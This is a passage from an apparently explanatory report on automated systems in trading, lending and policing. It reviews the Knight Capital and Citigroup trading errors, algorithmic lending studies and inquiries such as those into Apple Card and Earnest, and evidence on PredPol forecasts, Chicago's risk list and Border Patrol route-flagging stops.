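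In July 2012, Knight installed new code that was meant to replace Power Peg and used the same on-off setting. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. When the setting was turned on the following week, seven servers ran the new code and the eighth ran Power Peg. With no working counter, Power Peg kept buying and selling after the customers' orders were complete.

The faulty software turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Employees tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but this activated Power Peg on those servers too. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not automatically stop trading.

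In 37 companies' shares, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10 per cent. Some outside investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones. The SEC settled the case for $12 million, in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

Knight's software malfunctioned by failing to stop after it completed each order. Knight lacked a control that compared the orders entering this part of its software with those leaving it. Such a check could have exposed the error quickly, but it would not have flagged the E-mini program, because its owner intended to sell 75,000 contracts.

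### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported that on 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell a group of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended size.

A Citigroup trader mistakenly entered an order to sell $444 billion of shares. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the other $189 billion went to a program designed to sell in portions over the rest of the day. Selling gradually left time for somebody to notice the error, and the trader cancelled the order after the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European markets. That was 24 times as much as the trader had meant to sell, but less than 1 per cent of what the program had received.

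The program worked as designed, but a person gave it the wrong instruction and weak controls let too much of it through. The harm therefore differs from both Knight's malfunction and the side effect in 2010. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a fine of £27.8 million, after a 30 per cent discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of UK banks, added £33.9 million in its own *Final Notice* (2024), citing a rule that requires effective controls on algorithmic trading.

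### Learning programs in the records

These programs mostly followed fixed rules. People chose the 9 per cent target, wrote Knight's code and designed the program that spread Citigroup's sales over the day. The high-frequency traders are harder to classify because Kirilenko and colleagues identified them by how they traded, and an order to buy 100 shares looks the same whether a person wrote the rule behind it or software learned it. Market records are therefore good evidence that automated trading can have side effects, but they cannot show whether learning makes them more likely.

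No published inquiry appears to have traced a market disturbance in 2025 or 2026 to a reinforcement-learning program or a language-model agent. The closest candidate is the false tariff report of April 2025, when programs that trade on headlines may have driven part of the jump in share prices. This lack of cases is only mildly reassuring. AFM found in 2026 that fully autonomous agents were not yet widespread, so they had had few chances to cause trouble. Investigators could also miss their role without the firms' own logs, because the records used in the flash crash research identify accounts but not the software that used them.

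No published field evidence appears to show learning programs jointly restraining their trading in a securities market, as they did in Dou and colleagues' simulations. Human dealers, however, have given investors reason to worry about coordination. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as $20⅛, for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. As a result, the spread on those shares was usually at least 25 cents. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares suddenly began to use odd eighths, and their spreads fell sharply.

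The eighths missing from their price quotes exposed the Nasdaq dealers. Trading programs that only placed slightly smaller orders would leave no such gap in the data. A researcher would have to estimate how much the programs would have traded if they had been competing, which requires knowing what information they had about each share's value. The researcher sets that value in a simulation, but nobody observes it directly in a real market.

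The London races show that a few firms can meet in the same market thousands of times a day, which gives them many chances to learn how the others behave. But those firms were competing for gains of half a tick. They may still compete less aggressively in other ways, such as in the size of their orders or the spreads they quote, and the number of races doesn't show whether they do.

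## What loan records and legal cases show about automated lending

Lenders eventually learn whether each borrower repaid, so researchers can check whether the price of a loan matched its risk. Studies of US loans have found groups that paid too much or too little for their risk, though not always the groups that critics of automated lending expected. The records contain much less about applicants who were refused.

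### Mortgages under a more flexible model

Ramadorai's comparison of two models on nine million US mortgages comes from *Predictably Unequal?* by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022). They matched mortgage applications, which list income, loan size and race, with records of credit scores, interest rates and later payments. They counted borrowers who fell at least 90 days behind within three years as defaulters.

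The conventional model was a logit, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results. In its simplest form, an extra $10,000 of income always changes the score by the same amount. The main machine-learning model was a random forest, which sorts borrowers through many sets of branching questions and averages the results. With this model, extra income can change the prediction a lot for poor borrowers and hardly at all for rich ones.

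A made-up example shows how this flexibility can affect racial groups differently. Suppose a third of borrowers have light debts, a third have moderate debts and a third have heavy debts, with default rates of 1, 2 and 9 per cent. The best straight line through these rates predicts 0, 4 and 8 per cent. A flexible model predicts all three rates correctly, so switching to it lowers the estimate for people with moderate debts and raises it for everyone else. A racial group in which moderate debts are common will gain more from the switch, even if race has nothing to do with who defaults.

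Fuster and colleagues also calculated which mortgages lenders would offer with each model. Machine learning widened the differences in interest rates between and within racial groups. But it also increased the share of disadvantaged applicants who would get a mortgage, as the researchers explained in a column for VoxEU, an economics website. The table shows how both can happen, using 100 invented applicants from one group and a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10 per cent.

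| Applicants | Risk in the old model | Risk in the new model | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4% | 2% | Cheaper loan |
| 30 | 4% | 6% | Dearer loan |
| 20 | 12% | 8% | Approved instead of refused |
| 20 | 12% | 16% | Still refused |

Approvals rise from 60 to 80, while the average risk of the approved borrowers rises from 4 to 5 per cent, and the average interest rate rises with it. Part of that increase comes from people who previously had no loan, so a higher average rate for a group doesn't prove that the group is worse off. The 30 borrowers whose loans become more expensive are worse off, although if the new estimates are right, the safer borrowers had been subsidising them.

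The study's approvals and rates are calculated from mortgages that lenders had already granted, and no lender in the study changed models. The results for people whom lenders had refused therefore depend on extrapolation.

*Invisible Primes* (2022), by Marco Di Maggio and colleagues, compares the decisions a US online lending platform made using a new model with those a traditional model would have made. The traditional model would have refused more applicants. The applicants who benefited most from the new model had low credit scores and short credit histories but were unlikely to default.

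### Has the model worked out the borrower's race?

A model can also treat racial groups differently by reconstructing race from other information, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. Suppose that in the debt example, debt has no effect on default, but members of one group default more often for a reason missing from the file, perhaps because they have fewer relatives who can help in an emergency. If most of them have either light or heavy debts, a flexible model will raise its default estimates for borrowers at both extremes. It then penalises people for belonging to the group, along with anyone else who has similar debts.

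The lender would see nearly the same pattern in both versions of the example, with higher estimates for light and heavy debts than for moderate ones. The researchers therefore separated the two explanations by improving the conventional model in two steps. They first added race to the logit and measured how much its predictions improved. Then they kept race as an input and replaced the logit with a random forest. If machine learning helped mainly by reconstructing race, most of the total improvement should have come from the first step, because inferring race from other data adds nothing once race is an input.

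The first step produced less than 10 per cent of the improvement in a 2018 draft, according to the VoxEU column, and nearer 30 per cent in a 2020 draft. In the published paper, Fuster and colleagues still attribute the changes in interest rates mainly to flexibility. The test is imperfect because adding race to a logit shifts the estimates for a whole group by a single amount. If income, for example, predicts default differently across groups, a random forest can use that pattern, and the test will count the gain as flexibility.

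If triangulation were the main cause, a regulator could ask lenders to remove the inputs that reveal race. If flexibility is the main cause, removing them would make the estimates less accurate and might raise prices for some good borrowers. Even an accurate estimate can reflect past injustice. The researchers accept that one group may have riskier finances because of how society treated it.

### Credit files that contain too little

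Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, traced imprecise credit scores mainly to files with few past loans. They studied VantageScore 3.0, a credit score widely used in the US.

An imprecise credit score can exclude good borrowers even if it is right on average. Suppose half the members of a group repay with probability 0.95 and half with probability 0.75, but their credit files are too thin to tell them apart. The lender rates them all at 0.85. If it requires 0.9, it refuses everyone, including the half who qualify, and if it requires 0.8, it approves everyone, including the half who don't. Thin files don't always reduce the number of loans, but they make it harder for lenders to identify good borrowers.

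Some lenders make this worse by reporting only unpaid loans. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday, don't usually tell credit agencies when a customer repays, but unpaid payday loans often appear in credit reports, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). A borrower who repays ten such loans and fails to repay one may have only the unpaid one on file. Credit files also contain mistakes. The report cites a 2013 US government study that found errors serious enough to raise the cost of borrowing in 5 per cent of consumers' files.

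### Different mortgage rates for the same risk

To show that a lender overcharges a group, a researcher has to rule out that the group is riskier to lend to. Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace did this in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022) by studying mortgages on which the lender didn't bear the risk of default. Many US lenders pay a fee to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two government-supported companies, to take on that risk. The fee depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. If a lender pays the same fee on two loans but charges the borrowers different interest rates, it can't justify the difference by the risk of default.

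On mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than other borrowers with the same risk. The researchers estimated the extra cost at more than $450 million a year across these mortgages and those insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). The gap on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mortgages was about the same at online and traditional lenders, but on some FHA mortgages it was smaller at online lenders. Poets&Quants (2019), a news site about business schools, adds in an article on the 2019 working paper that online lenders were no more likely than human mortgage bankers to reject minority applicants.

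An online lender that never meets its customers can still charge more to those who live where there is little competition or who are unlikely to compare offers. A program that sets prices to maximise profit could learn to do this without any information about race, and any resulting racial gap in prices would be a side effect.

An interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. US borrowers can pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, for a lower rate. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo examined rates, points and fees for FHA mortgages, and reported in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2020) that differences in points offset the racial gaps in rates. Black, Hispanic and white borrowers faced the same choices but picked different combinations of rates and points. This is a serious objection to any estimate based on rates alone, at least for FHA mortgages.

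### Comparing the profit on each group's loans

When the lender bears the risk itself, a higher interest rate may be a fair price for a riskier loan. Comparing default rates between groups can also mislead. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10 per cent. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk of 2 per cent and most in another have a risk of 8 per cent, the second group will default more often, even though the lender applied the same standard to both.

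Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, compared profits instead, using an idea from the economist Gary Becker. Suppose a competitive lender wants an 8 per cent return on one-year loans and loses everything when a borrower defaults. If a share d of borrowers default, it must charge an interest rate r such that

(1 − d)(1 + r) = 1.08.

The lender charges 13.7 per cent interest to a group with a 5 per cent default rate and 20 per cent to a group with a 10 per cent default rate, and it earns 8 per cent on both. If it wrongly believes that the second group's default rate is 8 per cent, it charges that group only 17.4 per cent and earns about 5.7 per cent. An unusually low return on a group therefore suggests that the lender undercharged the group for its risk, and an unusually high return suggests that it overcharged.

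The researchers applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that a large US online platform made in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision. The platform is not allowed to ask applicants their race, so it estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names. For each group, the researchers added up all payments month by month and calculated the internal rate of return, the annual discount rate at which the repayments are worth the amount lent.

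| Borrowers | Annual return |
|---|---|
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 7.7% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

Relative to their risk, Black borrowers paid less for loans than other racial groups, and women paid about $80 a year more than men on a $10,000 debt.

The two studies cover different products, which may explain why the result for Black borrowers seems to contradict the mortgage study. Personal-loan lenders can lose money by underestimating risk. Lenders of guaranteed mortgages have passed on most of that risk, so the remaining price differences are more likely to come from how much competition the lender faces or how hard borrowers bargain.

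### Why the returns differed

The platform sought a higher return on riskier loans, but this does not explain the gaps. It would do so only if Black borrowers and men were safer than the others, but they defaulted more often, and the platform's target returns for them were among the highest. The targets also barely differed between groups, and all were close to 6.8 per cent.

The more likely cause is an error in the platform's risk estimates. The platform gave the researchers its model's inputs but not its risk scores, so they trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or sex. Their model underestimated defaults by Black borrowers and slightly overestimated defaults by women. The platform's prices fit this explanation, since among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted slightly less often than men.

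When the researchers added race and sex to their model, these errors disappeared, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, the model ranked the defaulter as riskier 66.5 per cent of the time without race and sex, and 66.7 per cent of the time with them. A lender comparing the two versions by this measure would have almost no reason to prefer either. Yet the researchers estimate that adding race and sex would raise the approval rate for women by about 1.5 percentage points, cut the rate for Black borrowers by about 3 points, and raise Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 percentage points.

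US law forbids lenders from using race or sex in this way. The ban dates from the 1970s, when the main worry was prejudiced loan officers. Here it rules out the most direct way to correct an error that costs women money. Coots and colleagues suggest that lenders could look for other facts that explain the differences in default, but they don't know which facts would work or how easy they would be to collect.

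Cheaper loans for Black borrowers aren't necessarily good for them either. In the delayed-impact model, a loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would, so some of the 3 per cent might be better off without the loan.

### Where the profit test can mislead

Borrowers also influence returns by choosing which offers to accept. If men compare offers more carefully than women and take only the cheaper loans, the lender will earn less from men even if its offers were equally fair. An earlier version of the study, *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, checked for this using data on 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023. It estimated the return on each approved applicant's first offer as if everyone had accepted it, and the gaps remained. This suggests that borrowers' choices don't explain the gaps, but it is not conclusive, because the check predicts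 returns on declined loans from loans that other people took.

Returns also depend on events after the loan. Borrowers who took out three-year loans in 2019 were still repaying them during the pandemic, which put many people out of work. If the pandemic affected the groups differently, their returns could differ even though the platform had priced the loans sensibly given what it knew in 2019. This could also explain why women defaulted less often than men at any given interest rate. Repeating the test on loans from other years would help show whether the pandemic was the cause.

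The test covers only people who got loans. If a lender refused half its qualified Black applicants at random and treated the rest normally, returns would be equal across groups and the test would not detect the discrimination. Mistakes in guessing race from names and addresses also put some people in the wrong group, so the real gaps may be larger than those measured.

A lender can also pass the test by overcharging every group equally. In the earlier example, a borrower with a 10 per cent risk of default should pay 20 per cent interest. Suppose the lender charges 30 per cent to people who don't compare offers, and earns 17 per cent on them. If such people are equally common in every group, every group will be equally profitable. The harm falls on people who find it hard to shop around, whatever their race or sex.

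Personalised pricing of this kind can raise profit without improving the estimate of risk. If the overcharged borrowers belong disproportionately to a protected group, the pricing may be unlawful. Coots and colleagues note that US courts have accepted differences in creditworthiness as a justification for price gaps between groups but have rejected "market forces". They add that nobody has yet tested this principle in court for algorithmic pricing.

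### Earning more from borrowers' mistakes

A lender can also profit from how it designs and advertises a loan. In *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?* (2016), Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar examined the card offers that US companies sent to households by post. Less educated households received more offers with low introductory interest rates and high fees for paying late or exceeding the credit limit. Offers with air miles went mainly to the most educated households and relied much less on these delayed fees.

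The delay matters because people often expect to behave better than they do. Suppose one card costs $60 a year and another has no annual fee but charges $35 for each late payment. A customer who expects never to pay late will choose the second card. If she then pays late four times, she owes $140 in fees. The company gains from her mistake, so it has no reason to warn her if its only objective is profit.

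This strategy has a limit because customers who run up fees may also default. When US states made unemployment benefits more generous, which protected people from sudden losses of income, card companies relied more on delayed fees. This suggests the companies were balancing the extra fees against the risk of default. Ru and Schoar studied offers, not what each household eventually paid, and the offers do not show whether software or marketing staff chose the targets.

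In 2012 the US bank Wells Fargo settled with the federal government after an investigation showed that it had steered Black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages, which cost more and are meant for riskier borrowers, while offering cheaper loans to similarly qualified white borrowers. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which recounts the case, says that borrowers with subprime loans are more likely to default than similar borrowers with ordinary ones. Defaults caused by bad loans then enter the credit records used to train later models.

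### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap in his household. Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days. Many people suspected that its software discriminated against women.

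For its investigation, the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. The department found no intentional discrimination and no unlawful disparate impact, which is unjustified harm that a neutral rule causes to a protected group. US federal agencies have been moving away from the disparate impact doctrine since 2025.

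Most of the couples who complained shared money but not a credit history. Only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several cards and the other only one. Most card companies let a customer add a spouse to an account, but Apple Card did not, so each spouse had to apply separately.

This is good evidence against the original accusation, but the department and Coots and colleagues asked different questions. Suppose 6 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women with the same credit score default. A bank that gives both the same limit will pass a comparison of people with equal scores, even though the women are safer customers. Coots and colleagues cite research showing that credit scores overestimate women's risk among subprime borrowers. The department's report contains no comparison of repayment by sex and no figures from its statistical analysis, so outsiders can't tell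 whether Apple Card had this problem. The department warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate old inequalities.

The department also criticised the bank's customer service. An agent had been unable to explain the entrepreneur's result, and new cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal against their limit. US law requires a lender to give reasons for refusing credit but not for offering a low limit. The bank could explain each decision when the department asked, so most of the confusion was avoidable. The bank dropped the six-month wait after the complaints became public.

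Goldman Sachs had also tried to widen access to credit by letting some applicants with little or no credit history share which Apple devices they had bought and how they had paid. Those approved got a limit of up to $2,500. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate.

### Earnest's student loans

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, according to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. Earnest denied breaking the law, and no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement documents include no estimate of how many people lost a loan or paid too much.

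The clearest example of a side effect comes from Earnest, which scored applicants for student loan refinancing using the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default. An applicant with a good income and no missed payments could lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. A college's average is a poor measure of an individual's ability to repay, although it may improve a forecast if the lender knows little else.

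Staff made many of the choices at issue, although the announcement emphasised artificial intelligence. Earnest's first refinancing model was a scorecard, and people chose its inputs and weights based on what they expected to predict default. Earnest stopped using the Cohort Default Rate in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement. Until 2018, its underwriters could also override the model, for example to offer a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. They sometimes treated applicants with similar finances differently.

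The office alleged that Earnest then designed a model for new student loans partly or wholly to copy these earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model uses past approval as a proxy for creditworthiness. If an underwriter wrongly refused good applicants from a certain college, the model scores better in training by refusing them too, and then repeats the mistake on many more applicants.

Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused anyone who lacked at least a green card, which gives a foreigner permanent residence in the US. It did not assess whether these applicants could repay. This rule was a deliberate exclusion, so better predictions of default would not have removed it.

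Rejected applicants also received wrong or vague explanations. Staff had to choose reasons from a menu that sometimes omitted factors the model used, such as the ranking of the applicant's school. When the software gave no specific reason, an employee had to work out why the application was rejected without being able to see how the model produced the decision. An applicant who gets the wrong reason may spend months fixing something that had no effect on the decision.

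Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using school rankings and the Cohort Default Rate, test its models every year for unfair effects, and keep records of each applicant's inputs, score, offered price and later repayment. An auditor with estimates of borrowers' race and sex and a record of their monthly payments could run the profit test on Earnest's loans, but the test would not cover refused applicants.

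## What police records and wrongful arrests show

No officers patrolled according to the Oakland simulation, and the patrol trials collected little about the people officers stopped. Leaked forecasts, police files and court cases show where the software predicted crime and sometimes whom officers arrested, but police seldom record whether a forecast led to an arrest.

### Where PredPol's forecasts fell

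In 2021, The Markup analysed forecasts that PredPol had made for police departments and never released for independent study. Reporters at Gizmodo, a technology news site, had found them in a cloud storage folder that needed no password and was linked from a page on the Los Angeles police website. After discarding incomplete and doubtful data, The Markup had 5.9 million forecasts for 38 US cities and counties, made between 2018 and early 2021. Each marked a square 500 feet (about 150 metres) wide for officers to patrol during a shift.

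The Markup ranked the neighbourhoods in each place by their number of forecasts and compared the top 5 per cent with the place as a whole. The most targeted neighbourhoods had a higher share of Black or Latino residents in 32 of the 38 places, and a higher share of households earning less than $45,000 in 27. The least targeted neighbourhoods were whiter than average in 28 places. The pattern was weaker across all neighbourhoods than at the extremes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the typical correlation between forecasts and population was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents.

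These neighbourhoods were census areas much larger than the squares, so some comparisons could mislead. Several squares in rich white areas covered shopping-centre car parks. But The Markup also looked at single blocks within 135 areas whose population had changed little. In 89 of those areas, the targeted blocks had more Black and Latino residents than the area around them.

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the software had no information about who lived where. If a neighbourhood received more squares, he said, its residents were reporting more crime. He also said the data were wrong, partly because they included reports generated after some departments had stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed forecasts that fell outside the periods of use it had confirmed.

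MacDonald's explanation is compatible with The Markup's finding. The Markup measured who lived in the targeted places but not how much crime happened there, so it could not tell whether those places received more attention than their crime warranted. Patrols can also protect nearby residents, as MacDonald argued about a study led by one of PredPol's founders. The study estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. A modified version of the algorithm narrowed the gap but was less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, saying it would reduce protection where the most victims lived.

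Police in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug-related offences, although the company defended its software by saying it did not predict drug crime. MacDonald said the company advised against such forecasts but left the choice to each department.

The biggest gap in the data is in patrol records. The Markup filed more than 100 requests for police records, but only two departments supplied logs of officers' visits to the squares, and one of those logs covered two days. In arrest records from eleven departments, arrest rates inside the squares were about the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime that day. This could mean that patrols had little effect or that officers ignored the forecasts. In Los Angeles, an official review found that officers spent less than a minute at most locations.

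At one public housing complex in Jacksonville, Texas, the software forecast an assault 3,276 times in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that period, four of them for assault or domestic violence and most of the rest for drug possession or outstanding warrants. PredPol said the forecasts repeated because the department had created too many shifts. Without patrol logs, nobody can tell whether the forecasts brought any officers to the complex.

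Only 13 police departments answered The Markup's questions, and 11 of them had stopped using the software. Piscataway's police chief called it "a useless tool". The department in Decatur, Georgia, was still using it and said it helped officers decide where to patrol.

### How often the forecasts matched a crime

Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied the longer of the two patrol logs. It listed visits to only 129 of 23,760 forecast squares, so few that the reporters suspected missing records. Police officials then said the department had bought the software but rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. This made Plainfield a good place to test the software's accuracy, because patrols could hardly have prevented the crimes it forecast.

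The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counted a prediction as a match if someone reported that type of crime in that place during that shift. The table covers about ten months of 2018.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 5,766 | 10,141 |
| Forecasts that matched a crime | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
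| Crimes that the software had forecast | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Crimes that random squares would catch | about 2% | about 4% |

The Markup concluded that the software was only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That seems fair for burglary but harsh for robbery and assault. With 139 crimes and 5,766 forecasts, even a perfect forecaster would have scored only 2.4 per cent if each crime matched one forecast. The last row is a rough calculation that assumes a city of six square miles and 12-hour forecasts. By that calculation, the software correctly forecast about seven times as many robberies and assaults as random guessing would have, and almost twice as many burglaries.

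Random guessing is a weak comparison, though. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5 per cent of the city's blocks. A fixed list of those blocks would have captured about 11 times as many incidents as the same number of blocks chosen at random, without any daily forecasts, although nobody could have drawn up the exact list in advance. Experienced officers know many such places already. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, a former customer, wrote that her officers often thought they could make similar predictions themselves.

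The low match rate also matters to a department paying for the patrols. At 0.6 per cent, officers would have to visit about 180 squares to reach one where a robbery or assault would happen. Visits in Plainfield averaged about 20 minutes, so that would take about 60 hours.

The company, by then called Geolitica, was planning to close at the end of 2023. Its engineers moved to SoundThinking, another police technology firm, which said it had not bought the forecasting model's source code.

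### Chicago's list of people at risk

Chicago's police used software to rank people instead of places. In March 2013 they put 426 people on a pilot Strategic Subjects List, which was meant to reduce gun violence. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*.

The first version of the model estimated a person's risk of being murdered. It counted the murder victims who had previously been arrested with that person, and those who had previously been arrested with someone else who had been arrested with that person. It gave more weight to recent links.

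Headquarters gave these names to district commanders with almost no guidance on how to protect anyone. Most commanders told officers to visit the people on the list or approach any they noticed. Only one of the 22 districts formally offered help, sending a police commander and someone from a charity that arranged services. At the management meetings the researchers watched, more than two-thirds of the commanders' presentations did not mention the list.

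Because the police were unwilling to choose people for the list at random, Saunders and colleagues compared the people on it with others who had similar risk scores, ages and arrest records. Being on the list made no detectable difference to a person's chance of being shot or murdered over the following year. Murders in the city fell after the list appeared, but they had already been falling in the months before.

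People on the list had more contact with the police than the comparison group and were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is imprecise because it rests on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the comparison group. The police's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The statistical analysis is consistent with this, because the additional street contacts did not account for the additional arrests.

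If some of those arrested had fired the shots, the list helped to solve crimes. Saunders and colleagues say it may therefore have improved justice, but their data do not show how the cases ended. They found no convincing evidence that police attention had provoked more shootings, but could not rule it out, partly because four of the nine arrest records had no date for the shooting.

Even so, the police had used an estimate of who might be killed to find suspects. Having been arrested with someone who was later murdered is weak evidence of guilt. People who needed protection could come under suspicion just because of who they knew.

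Even with a better plan, police could not have used the list to prevent many murders. Only three of the city's 405 murder victims in the following year were among the 426 people on it. People on the list were more than 200 times as likely to be murdered as residents with no criminal record, but their risk was still just 0.7 per cent.

John Hollywood blamed poor implementation more than the idea of prediction. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2016), he said the programme "just got lost" among Chicago's other anti-crime programmes until police needed to find suspects. The model's developers improved it and reported that 29 per cent of the 400 people with the highest scores were involved in gun violence within 18 months, as victims or perpetrators. According to The Markup, the Chicago Sun-Times found in 2017 that 85 per cent of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some of whom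 had no record of violence.

Chicago's police stopped using the list in November 2019. Two months later the city's inspector general criticised its unreliable scores, inadequate training for officers and reliance on arrests that had not led to convictions.

### Flagging drivers by their journeys

Cameras beside US roads photograph the licence plates of passing vehicles and record the time and place. Police have long used the cameras to find stolen cars and known suspects. Combining records from many cameras also shows a driver's route, and software can flag routes that seem unusual even when nobody has reported a crime.

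*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, drew on court records, police messages and interviews with eight former officials. It describes how the US Border Patrol uses an algorithm to flag vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. An agent looks at the record and may pass a tip to local police, who then find a minor violation that justifies a stop. Officers call these "whisper stops" because they conceal the tip. The reporters could not find out exactly how the algorithm defines a suspicious route, but agents have treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as warning signs.

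In 2022, Alek Schott drove from Houston to a town in south Texas, stayed overnight at a hotel about 80 miles from Mexico and went to a business meeting with a colleague. A sheriff's deputy stopped him on his way home at the Border Patrol's request. The deputy accused him of drifting out of his lane, but dashcam footage later disproved this, according to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025). Officers held Schott for more than an hour, searched his truck and found nothing. Schott sued, and a Texas jury sided with him, Clubic's *Une IA juge leur comportement au volant suspect, la police les arrête* reports.

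Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was carrying parcels from immigrant families in South Carolina to the Mexican border in February 2025. A Texas officer, acting at the Border Patrol's request, stopped him for driving at 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. He agreed to a search, which found no contraband. The officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers who were used to paying that way. Prosecutors brought no charges and eventually dropped their attempt to seize the money, the truck and its trailer. The employer estimated his legal costs at $20,000.

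The licence-plate cameras recorded both men's journeys correctly. The mistake was to treat an unusual journey as a sign of crime, and officers made it worse by continuing after they had found nothing illegal. Police also have financial reasons to carry out such stops. Federal grants pay for local police to buy plate readers and work overtime on the Border Patrol's priorities, and police in many states can keep some of the property they seize. Neither fact proves that money influenced these two stops.

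Private companies sell similar tools to local police. Flock Safety, which runs a national network of licence-plate readers, began offering to flag suspicious movement patterns in 2025, according to *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025). Jay Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against mass surveillance. In a report on such traffic stops, which the ACLU published on 26 October 2026, he warned that the algorithms would catch far more innocent people than wrongdoers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns*.

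One driver in the report, Grace Knowles, said an officer stopped her for spending too long in the left lane during a road trip to Florida in September 2025. She said he then identified himself as an FBI agent and told her that her travel pattern had been flagged. He doubted she had been to New Orleans, because no camera had recorded her car there, until she showed him a museum pamphlet. Tom's Guide's *Police are using AI to track where you drive* notes that the ACLU has not identified the software. If her account is accurate, the agent took a gap in camera coverage as a reason to think she was lying.

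### Why most flagged drivers may be innocent

Whether Stanley's warning is right depends largely on the base rate, the share of all drivers who are carrying contraband. Suppose 100,000 drivers pass the cameras and 10 of them are smugglers. A system flags 9 of the 10, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, which is about 1,000 innocent drivers. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged drivers is a smuggler.

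The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. All the numbers are invented, and the system always catches nine smugglers in ten.

| Smugglers per 100,000 drivers | Innocent drivers wrongly flagged | Smugglers flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged drivers who are smugglers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |

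A former Border Patrol agent told the Associated Press that his programme in California found contraband 85 per cent of the time, once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. If 10 in every 100,000 drivers were smugglers, the system would have to wrongly flag fewer than two innocent drivers per 100,000 to reach that rate. His claim is more believable if smugglers were common on the roads he watched, or if he passed on only the most suspicious of many flagged cars. But a former official from another part of the agency knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's truck, the deputy who searched it said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens".

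None of these figures comes from a published count. Tau and Burke could not establish how many drivers the programme had affected. Because of selective observation, police also cannot easily count the smugglers the software missed. An agency that reports only its seizures will look successful no matter how many innocent people it stops.

### When the software gets the person or object wrong

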